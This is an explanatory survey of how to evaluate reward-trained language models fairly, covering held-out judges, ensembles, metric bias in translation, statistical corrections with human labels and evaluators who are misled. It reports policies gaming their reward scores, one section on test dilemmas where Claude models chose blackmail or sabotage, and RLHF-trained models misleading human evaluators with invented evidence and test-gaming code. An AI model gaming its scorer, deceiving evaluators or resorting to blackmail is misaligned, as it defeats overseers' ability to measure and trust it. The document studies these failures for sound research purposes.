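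The judges therefore got the direction right but overstated the trained policy's lead, at 50 points instead of the 42 people gave it. Excluding ties, the trained policy won 83% of the time according to the judges and 85% according to people, so most of the difference came from people calling more ties. The researchers treated this as a diagnostic check because the annotators were not experts and the sample was small. The check is still more relevant to their claim than a high score on RewardBench 2 would be, though it would not apply to the same policy after another thousand training steps.

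## How independent must a held-out judge be?

A held-out judge is useful only if it doesn't repeat the training scorer's mistakes, and two models can differ in many ways and still make the same ones. The judge may differ from the scorer in its training comparisons, random seed, pretrained model or model family, or it may be a different kind of judge. Using new comparisons or a new seed seems to help least. Using a new pretrained model helps more, and using a different kind of judge probably helps more still, but none of these guarantees unrelated errors.

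### Two halves of the same data

The easiest approach is to split the human comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divided Anthropic's data into two equal halves and trained reward models on each. They then trained a policy with a reward model from the first half and scored its outputs with reward models from the second. These judges were not trained on the first half's labels, so a policy that exploited a few mislabelled pairs there would gain no advantage in their scores.

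The policies and reward models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, while in the other, each trained against a reward model of its own size. Held-out judges of all seven sizes scored every policy, which gave 49 combinations of policy and judge per set.

Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, the researchers subtracted each model's average score on a common set of texts. This does not put the models on the same scale, and the same policies showed bigger gains when scored by larger judges. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are better at distinguishing between policies. A gap between the scorer's and the judge's results is therefore easiest to interpret when both models are the same size.

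The training scorer's and held-out judge's scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the training scorer gave higher averages, and the gap widened. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored badly with the 52-billion-parameter model.

Splitting the data reduces a reward model's accuracy only slightly. A formula that the team fitted to its helpfulness comparisons implies that training on half of them lowers accuracy by about one percentage point at most.

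However, Bai and colleagues called these experiments inconclusive because both reward models might fail in the same way. The two halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, who had mostly compared answers from 52-billion-parameter models, and the reward models had the same pretraining. Although a gap between the two scores is a good sign that the policy is exploiting its scorer, finding no gap is only weak evidence against exploitation.

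The team also asked crowdworkers to chat with saved copies of its later policies. Two policies replied at each turn, and the crowdworker picked the better reply. By this measure the policies improved a great deal during training, but less than the reward model had predicted.

Much of the gap came from differences in the conversations being scored and had little to do with exploitation. During training, the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had written, whereas crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies they were comparing. When the researchers ran the reward model on the crowdworkers' conversations, a large part of the gap disappeared. This reward model had been trained on all the available data, so the researchers had no held-out half to test whether splitting the data would have detected the rest of the gap.

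### Same comparisons, different pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues argue in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that the shared pretraining may have led Bai and colleagues to understate the exploitation. To measure the effect of shared pretraining, they pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

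On ordinary test comparisons, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. For Reddit summaries, the largest averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more about which of many outputs was best. When one reward model picked the best of up to 64 summaries, others from the same pretraining run scored its picks lower than it did, and those from different runs scored them lower still. Two reward models from different runs chose a different best-of-16 output more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further.

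A judge that shares the scorer's pretraining will therefore tend to overrate the policy, and the problem persisted at the largest size, 3 billion parameters. A new pretraining seed is still a small change, since the architecture, the source of the web text and the preference data stayed the same. A reward model built on an unrelated language model would probably disagree more with the scorer.

The same study compared two judges. One was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data as the training scorers. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen this data and was prompted to compare pairs of outputs. PaLM 2's comparisons showed more damage from reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as the policies drifted. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a judge trained on the same preference data as the training scorer can overestimate a policy.

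No people rated these outputs, so PaLM 2 may have penalized something that readers would not mind. But the researchers also inspected the policies themselves and found bloated and formulaic outputs, which makes PaLM 2's harsher judgment more believable.

### Can several scorers correct one another?

If reward models make different mistakes, a team could train the policy on several at once. Such a group is called an *ensemble*. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data, with different random seeds for the final layer and the order of the examples. They combined the five scores $R_1, \dots, R_5$ in three ways. The first was a plain average, $\bar{R}$, and the others were more cautious:

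$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i \qquad\qquad R_{\text{uncertain}} = \bar{R} - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_5)$$

Taking the minimum protects the policy from an error as long as at least one member does not make it. The second formula lowers the reward when the members disagree, and $\lambda$ sets by how much.

Coste and colleagues used a larger gold reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had in their simulations, and in some runs flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, the gold score did not decline under either cautious formula, but it did decline under the plain average when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average single reward model.

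For PPO, the cautious formulas reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger to prevent overoptimisation, which noticeably lowered the final score. This is strong evidence that even reward models with the same pretraining disagree enough to be useful. But, like other simulations of this kind, the experiment did not reveal the gold model's own errors.

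Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and were less optimistic. With a larger T5 model as the judge, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of reward models that shared the same pretraining, and to 90% with an ensemble from five different pretraining runs. The ensemble with different pretraining runs also worked better under reinforcement learning, but it did not prevent exploitation.

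The failures were easy to see. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers did, both with the full ensemble and with three of its five members. In summarisation, the policy trained with the ensemble doubled the length of its outputs and copied more of the source text. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became short and left out numbers, because a summary that states little contains few errors.

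All the ensemble members had learned roughly the same associations and applied them in the same way to outputs far from their training data. Their scores for those outputs agreed, so a penalty for disagreement had no effect.

Adding more scorers would not remove the errors they share. In the earlier example, the scorer's errors varied as much as true quality, so half of the gain was real. If five such scorers had errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, training on their average would raise the real share of the gain to five-eighths. With unlimited scorers, it would reach only two-thirds.

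Averaging helps even less when the ensemble is the judge. In the same example, if ten held-out judges each have errors that correlate at 0.5 with the scorer's, their average would overstate the gain by 0.62, the same amount as one such judge alone. Averaging reduces random noise, but it reduces the overstatement only if the judges share less of the training scorer's error than the single judge they replace.

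Researchers have also looked for ensembles that need less compute, usually by having several reward models share most of their weights. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews this work and cites a comparison of two such designs. In one, the members differed only in their final layer. In the other, each member had its own small adjustments throughout the network. The second design was better at preventing exploitation, which fits the general pattern that more varied members help more.

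### The evidence from machine translation

Translation researchers have used human ratings to test how independent a held-out judge must be. They already knew that a learned metric overrates translations it was used to select, but they had often assumed that a different metric could score them fairly. Welbl and colleagues similarly filtered text with one toxicity classifier and graded it with another.

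Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested that assumption in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They generated 128 candidate translations of each passage with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, then used each of many metrics to pick one. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single translation by always taking the most probable next word. The table shows how other metrics scored the translations picked using MetricX-QE, which rates a translation by comparing it with the source text.

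| Judge | Greedy baseline | Picked by MetricX-QE | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE itself (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.35 | better |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 | better |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 | better |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 78.3 | better |
| COMET22 | 85.2 | 84.4 | worse |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 75.6 | worse |
| chrF (character overlap with a reference) | 57.2 | 49.3 | worse |

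Human raters considered these translations worse than the greedy ones. MetricX, which is in the same family as MetricX-QE, scored them much higher than the greedy ones, and two metrics from the COMET family showed smaller improvements.

The last three metrics are not necessarily more trustworthy. COMET22, also from the COMET family, gave high scores to translations it had picked itself, although people saw no general improvement in those either. The chrF score fell for the picks of every MetricX, COMET and BLEURT model in the main comparison, probably because a good translation can use different words from the reference. A very different judge may avoid the scorer's errors but make others in the opposite direction.

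Human raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs, with the same rater marking every version of a passage. Translations chosen using a single metric were generally no better than the greedy translations. In four cases they were significantly worse, although they had scored significantly higher on other learned metrics.

In one example, a customer asks in Chinese whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both picked a fluent translation that wrongly says the seller doesn't have the item in stock. COMET22 and CometKiwi scored that translation lower than the greedy one, so either metric would have detected the error.

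Kovacs and colleagues got better results with an ensemble, which combined several learned metrics with simple overlap formulas such as chrF. They ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and kept the one with the best average rank. Human raters found these translations significantly better than the greedy ones. Because of this mix, the metrics had less in common than five copies of T5, and the researchers suggest that their different biases partly cancelled out.

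Selection with one metric has sometimes worked. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) found that professional translators preferred translations chosen with BLEURT to those from a standard search for the most probable text. Kovacs and colleagues think selection used to help mainly by making translations more fluent, whereas newer models already produce fluent translations. The learned metrics may have had the same biases in 2021, but the real gains were large enough to outweigh them. The 2024 study used only one rater per passage and one translation model, so the balance between gains and biases could differ in other settings.

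The organisers of WMT, an annual machine translation contest, treat this bias as a known problem. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations. They said a ranking based on human evaluation would replace the automatic one.

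Some developers have since switched to language models as judges. *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere's report on its translation model, cites a 2025 finding that XCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation, whereas strong language models do. Cohere observed the same in its own tests and used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. The older metrics may have become less reliable partly because developers optimised models against them, though good translations are also harder to rank than bad ones.

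New judges can have their own unexplained preferences. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that ranked the contest's entries within each language pair. Translations that people made by correcting a machine draft had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while those people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. Correction may produce better translations, or the judge may favour text that began as machine output. The developers left the question to the contest's human evaluation.

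### Is a newer version of the same model independent?

Changing the model version is a much smaller step than changing the metric. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) relied on a change of version in *Beyond Correctness*, in an experiment with search agents, which are language models that alternate between reasoning, querying a search engine and reading the results. They wanted the agent's reasoning to take account of what it had just read, which they call information-think faithfulness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 27,000 passages of reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, learned to imitate these labels, and its scores became part of the agent's reward.

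Zhou and colleagues say they designed the evaluation to reduce circularity. They used a later model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to judge their first set of results, which they describe as decoupled from the training reward. However, other teams had already trained the agents in those results without this reward, so there was no circularity to remove. For their own agent, they say they used the imitation model for both training and evaluation. The agent's average faithfulness over seven question sets rose from 0.608 to 0.697, but these scores appear to come from the same model that scored it during training.

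Claude 4.5 would not have been a very independent judge of the new agent either. On 3,000 examples, it matched Claude 3.7's labels 91.5% of the time. Claude 3.7's answers vary slightly between runs, and when the researchers ran it again, it matched its own earlier labels 92.0% of the time, only slightly more often than Claude 4.5 did.

Zhou and colleagues give this consistency as a reason not to relabel the data with Claude 4.5. That is sensible, but the same consistency undermines the claim that the two models are decoupled. Preference leakage between closely related models is another reason to be cautious about that claim.

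The paper also reports a human check, in which one of its authors labelled 100 examples. The imitation model agreed with the author on 91 of them, a Cohen's kappa of 0.819 with chance agreement at about 50%. Claude 3.7 agreed with the author on 85 and Claude 4.5 on 87.

This is good evidence that the imitation model had learned the task, although the 95% interval around 91% runs from about 84% to 95%. Its lead over the two Claude models could be luck, and with only one annotator, we can't tell whether other readers would apply the same standard. More importantly, the examples came from an agent that had not trained on this reward, so the check shows only that the scorer was accurate before training could teach a policy to exploit it.

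One training run suggests that exploitation was possible. When the researchers rewarded faithfulness from the start, the faithfulness score reached 0.766, but the agent answered only 43.3% of questions correctly, an outcome they describe as reward hacking. When they introduced the reward gradually after the first pass through the data, the score was 0.697 and accuracy was 44.7%.

The best evidence of real improvement comes from measures that involve neither Claude nor the classifier that imitates it. Accuracy, checked against an answer key, rose from 43.1% for the original agent to 44.7% for the new one, and three further runs came close to the new figure (44.2% to 44.6%). The share of final answers that appeared in the reasoning just before them also rose, from 80.8% to 86.9%, although the new agent's reward did not include that measure. The training probably did improve the agent, but these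 measures cannot show how much more faithful its reasoning became.

### When the test cases are too familiar

Even a fully independent judge can give a misleading result if the policy has trained on situations like those in the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier tests had placed Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this 22% of the time.

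The researchers first trained the model on about 30 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of such data. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

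The judge may have been right here. A model that declines to blackmail an engineer has behaved well in that scene, and an unrelated judge would presumably have reported the same fall. The error is treating good behaviour in these scenes as evidence about behaviour in general. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

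Data that looked much less like the test gave a better result. In this data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens of it reduced misbehaviour on the original test as much as 85 million tokens of test-like data did, and the model trained on it also did best on an older version of the wider audit.

The audit is imperfect too. Claude had rewritten the advice examples to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, and this step was essential. If the audit's grader applies similar principles, or is itself a Claude model, it may favour a model trained on those examples. The researchers also acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of failures.

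Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on staged dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas.

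## Can a small sample of human judgements repair the measurement?

A team that cannot afford human judgements of every output can usually afford a few hundred. It could report those alone and ignore the classifier. It could also use them to estimate the classifier's average error and subtract that from the classifier's result, which keeps the benefit of the classifier's much larger sample.

### The corrected estimate

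Suppose the judge gives an output the score $j$, and people would give it $h$. For a win rate, each is 1 if the policy's output beats its rival and 0 if it loses. The team wants the average of $h$ over everything the policy might write for the test prompts. It runs the judge on $N$ outputs, then draws another $n$ at random from the same policy and prompts and has both people and the judge score them. The corrected estimate is

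$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(h_k - j_k)$$

The first term is the result the team would have reported using the judge alone. The second is the average of the human score minus the judge's score. Over many random samples, the first term averages $E[j]$ and the second averages $E[h] - E[j]$. The judge's average cancels out, so the sum averages $E[h]$ and the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. If the judge marked every output as a win, the first term would be 1, the second would be the human win rate minus 1, and the sum would be the human win rate.

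This works even if the judge is also the training scorer, because the second term measures any inflation that training has caused. But the labelled outputs must come from the tuned policy. In the earlier best-of-16 example, the scorer's errors average zero on the reference model's outputs and 1.25 on the outputs the scorer selects. Labels collected before training would therefore correct none of the overstatement. A team comparing two policies against a common baseline needs a labelled sample from each policy, since one may exploit the judge more than the other.

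For example, suppose the judge reports a win rate of 70% on 10,000 outputs. On 300 labelled outputs, people put the win rate at 58% and the judge puts it at 69%, and they disagree on 20% of the individual verdicts. The corrected estimate is 70 + (58 − 69), or 59%. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(j)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h-j)}{n}}$$

The variance of $j$ is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The difference $h - j$ is always −1, 0 or 1, so its square averages 0.20, the disagreement rate, and its variance is 0.20 − 0.11², or 0.188. The standard error is 2.5 percentage points. The 300 human labels alone would give 58% with a standard error of 2.8 points. Reaching 2.5 points with human labels alone would take about 375 of them, so adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts reduces the standard error about as much as adding 75 human labels.

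The usual 95% interval around the corrected estimate runs from 54% to 64%. The interval around the judge's own figure is much narrower, 69% to 71%, but almost certainly excludes the true value. Nearly all of the uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from the labelled sample, so running the judge on a million outputs would barely change the standard error. Halving the standard error would take more than 1,300 human labels.

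### From word overlap to language-model judges

Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the difference estimator. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied a version of it to language systems in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, to try to reduce the cost of human evaluation of summaries and answers with the help of word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE. These metrics were not safe to use alone. In an earlier summarisation contest, teams had tuned their systems until the ROUGE scores matched those of human-written summaries, but people noticed hardly any improvement.

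How far a metric stretches a set of labels depends on two quantities. One is $\rho$, the correlation between the metric and the average human verdict on each output. The other is $\gamma$, which compares how much raters vary on the same output with how much quality varies between outputs. The metric multiplies the effective number of labels by

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma}$$

For most of the questions that Chaganty and colleagues put to raters, $\gamma$ was close to 1. At that value, a metric with a correlation of 0.5 with human judgement helps only as much as collecting 14% more labels, and even a perfect metric helps only as much as doubling the labels. In practice, the metrics saved 7% to 13% of the cost. The researchers also proved that no other unbiased method could guarantee a lower variance from the same information.

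Less noisy human judgements also helped. When raters edited a summary until it read well, instead of scoring it from 1 to 3, $\gamma$ fell from 1.00 to 0.36. But the amount of editing a summary needs is not quite the same as its overall quality, so this changed what the experiment measured.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops the idea into a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. For an average, the method gives the corrected estimate above. It also covers medians and regression coefficients, and the paper applies it to data from fields including astronomy and ecology.

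The method makes no assumptions about how the predictor works, but it requires the predictor to be independent of the labelled data. A team breaks this rule if it uses the same 300 labels to choose the best of several judge prompts and to calculate the correction. The chosen prompt will probably fit those 300 outputs a little better than the rest, so the correction will be slightly too small.

The plain correction can also be worse than the labels alone if the judge is very noisy. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this with a weight, $\lambda$, that adapts to the quality of the predictions:

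$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} h_k + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} j_k\right)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the plain correction, and setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves out the judge's scores. The best weight is the covariance of $h$ and $j$ divided by $(1 + n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(j)$. In the worked example it is about 0.61, which gives an estimate of 58.6% with a standard error of 2.3 points. This is as precise as an estimate from about 450 human labels alone, though only 300 were collected, so adding the weight improves precision more than the plain correction did.

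### How much can a judge save?

Even the best weighting has a limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for verdicts of the yes-or-no kind, no unbiased method can stretch the labels by more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. The limit applies however many outputs the judge scores. They also proved that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers are. In that case the judge can at most double the value of the labels.

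A judge that usually agrees with humans doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge's verdicts on its answers are right 90% of the time. In the best case, the judge catches every wrong answer and wrongly rejects an equal number of right ones. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels is then 0.44, and 300 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate as precise as 540 human labels alone. But a judge that approved every answer would also be right 90% of the time, and using it wouldn't save any labels.

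The assumption behind the limit fits a new model that is at least as good as its judge. It fits win rates less well, because they are often near 50% and most judges are right more often than that. If the true win rate is 50% and the judge errs equally in both directions, $\rho$ is twice the agreement rate minus one. Doubling the value of the labels then requires about 85% agreement, more than people usually reach with one another on open-ended tasks.

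When Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge for a chatbot test, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two for every model. On multiple-choice questions, the gain exceeded two only when strong models judged a much weaker one, and it was often far smaller. In the earlier applications of the method that they reviewed, gains rarely exceeded 50%.

A judge can save more labels than this if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or if there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. Choosing more carefully which outputs to label can also help a little. The limit applies only to the number of labels, and a team that already has a judge gets the extra precision with almost no extra work.

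Even if the correction saves little human labelling, skipping it can put models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues took Claude Sonnet's answers to a multiple-choice test and simulated better models by correcting some of its mistakes. When they graded all the models against GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate, the ranking was reversed. A better model lost points wherever it corrected a mistake that GPT-4 had also made.

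### What should a report include?

According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines still treat a language-model judge's output as the truth or rely on rough remedies, such as combining verdicts from several prompts. The paper's method builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists introduced in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. It uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of good outputs it approves, and its *specificity*, the share of bad outputs it rejects:

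$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{judge's approval rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The 1978 formula remains valid when the labelled sample and the test sample contain different shares of good outputs, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. The shares might differ because a team collected its labels earlier, or deliberately included many bad outputs to study the judge's errors. The difference estimator would then be biased.

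That condition is hard to defend after training against the judge, because training favours bad outputs that the judge approves. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% on the reference model's outputs. After training, half of the new policy's outputs are good. The judge still approves 90% of the good outputs but now rejects only half of the bad ones, so it approves 70% overall. The formula gives an estimate of 71% good outputs with the old error rates, and the correct 50% with error rates measured on the new policy's outputs.

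The formula is also less precise. In the worked example, the judge's sensitivity is 92% and its specificity 63%, and the corrected win rate is 59.8% with a standard error of 3.9 points, which is larger than the human labels alone would give. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real votes from Chatbot Arena. None of the seven judges would have given a more precise result than the human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to improve precision. The correction did reduce the average bias for all six chat models tested on Chatbot Arena, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time.

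In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when a team measures a judge's error rates on one model and reuses them for another. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and the answer key replaced human labels. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in biology.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
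|---|---|---|
| Answer key (true lead) | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Error rates from one shared sample | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Error rates from separate samples | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Weighted correction, separate samples | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction increased the error, and its 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have confidently concluded that the better model was worse. The judges were far better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but produced intervals about 100 points wide.

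The weighted correction, with separate labels for each model, was the only method that got the direction of the difference right. It still overstated the lead, and with twice as many labels its intervals did not contain the true value under either judge. When the judge is this poor, this method relies mostly on the labels, so an unrepresentative labelled sample is a likely reason.

In mathematics the two models were almost tied, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead. The judges' error rates for the two models were not clearly different, yet the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind. The weighted correction put the gap at 1 point or less, and its intervals included the true figure. So a check for equal error rates is not enough to justify sharing labels, especially when the models are close.

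Fiedler recommends that researchers state whether a result is corrected, how many labels they used, and whether they collected those labels separately for each model. They should also report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and explain what the intervals cover. If the judge is poor, they should weaken the claim rather than pick the correction that gives the most favourable number.

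### When people are part of the circle

All of these methods treat the human verdict as the truth, so if the raters share a consistent mistake, the corrected estimate will reproduce it.

Ziegler and colleagues warned against evaluating a policy with the labellers whose choices trained it. Training rewards the policy for exploiting any quirk in how those labellers work, so their approval shows only that it has learned to satisfy them.

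In their summarisation experiments, labellers preferred the policy's copied sentences to human-written summaries. The same labellers also preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the human-written summaries, on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. In a direct comparison, those three sentences narrowly beat the tuned policy's summaries. A larger sample or a statistical correction would only have measured the labellers' preference for copied text more precisely.

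The researchers also checked 30 summaries per dataset, looking only at whether the source supported every statement. The tuned policy's summaries passed in 26 of 30 cases for Reddit and 29 of 30 for news. A version that paraphrased more, because it had first learned from human-written summaries, passed in 11 of 30 and 20 of 30. So the labellers had rewarded a real difference in accuracy, but accuracy is only part of a good summary, and the instructions had not told them to penalise copying.

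People can also approve answers that are wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method described at the start.) In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

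For the reading task, the researchers trained policies with PPO against two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, a policy received a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. New evaluators then had three minutes to assess each answer or ten minutes to assess each program, and were paid more for correct verdicts.

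| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate before training | Evaluators' error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. Some trained models invented evidence or quoted the passage selectively. In programming, the trained policy wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others.

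### The dispute over the training setup

Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of standard preference training, but researchers who later tried to build on their code disputed that. In the reading task, the training code cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to about 480, so the policy usually lacked the text it needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check it.

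The critics repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer policy, gave both models the whole passage, and had the policy argue before it answered. Accuracy then rose with the reward, to about 70%. When they removed the full passages, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the original result, but probably not all.

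The original researchers replied that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may face the same problem. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They still consider the deception unintended. The critics answered that the paper never mentioned these choices, and that most developers would treat them as bugs.

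The critics have the stronger argument about standard training. If neither the policy nor its scorer has access to the evidence, the policy can learn little except how to sound right. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary preference training misleads people. However, the critics reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. In programming, they found that the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, which is a milder fault.

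The human results matter more than how the policies came about when deciding who can serve as a judge. Paid evaluators who were trying to be right approved more outputs even though the number of correct outputs had not increased. Even an unbiased estimate of their approval would therefore have shown an improvement that did not exist.

### Who should supply the labels?

The easiest remedy is to use fresh raters who had no part in the training data, because they would not share the original labelling team's habits or its reading of the instructions. They may still share weaknesses that most hurried readers have. The evaluators in the reading task were also fresh, and the policies' arguments misled them by exploiting those weaknesses.

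More time and expertise address that problem. The answer key for the reading task came from three to five people per question, who had no time limit. In the experiment on research plans described earlier, machine-learning experts noticed that the trained model's plans had become less feasible, a decline that self-grading had missed.

However, experts are hard to bring back. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with experts on business decisions, calls human evaluation the best method for open-ended tasks. It also warns that a second group of experts would give different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable. This is a serious obstacle if every new policy needs its own labels.

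A team could apply the correction a second time, using experts' verdicts to correct those of ordinary raters. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit applies to crowdworkers as well as to models. In the programming study, evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the results of the full set of tests. At that level, adding even unlimited ordinary ratings would help no more than collecting about 30% more expert labels.

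Tasks with checkable answers do not need raters to judge correctness. The study ran about 34 tests per problem on the programs, which exposed faults that both the training reward and the human evaluators had missed. Such checks do not measure tone or usefulness, and a policy can learn to exploit them if they are also its training reward, as the study's policy did with the two simple tests.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. Chaganty and colleagues had raters judge the reference answers in a popular question-answering dataset. The raters accepted only 73.5% of them, barely more than the share they accepted from the best system. The researchers inspected 30 of the rejected answers and found that the raters were right to reject nearly all of them.
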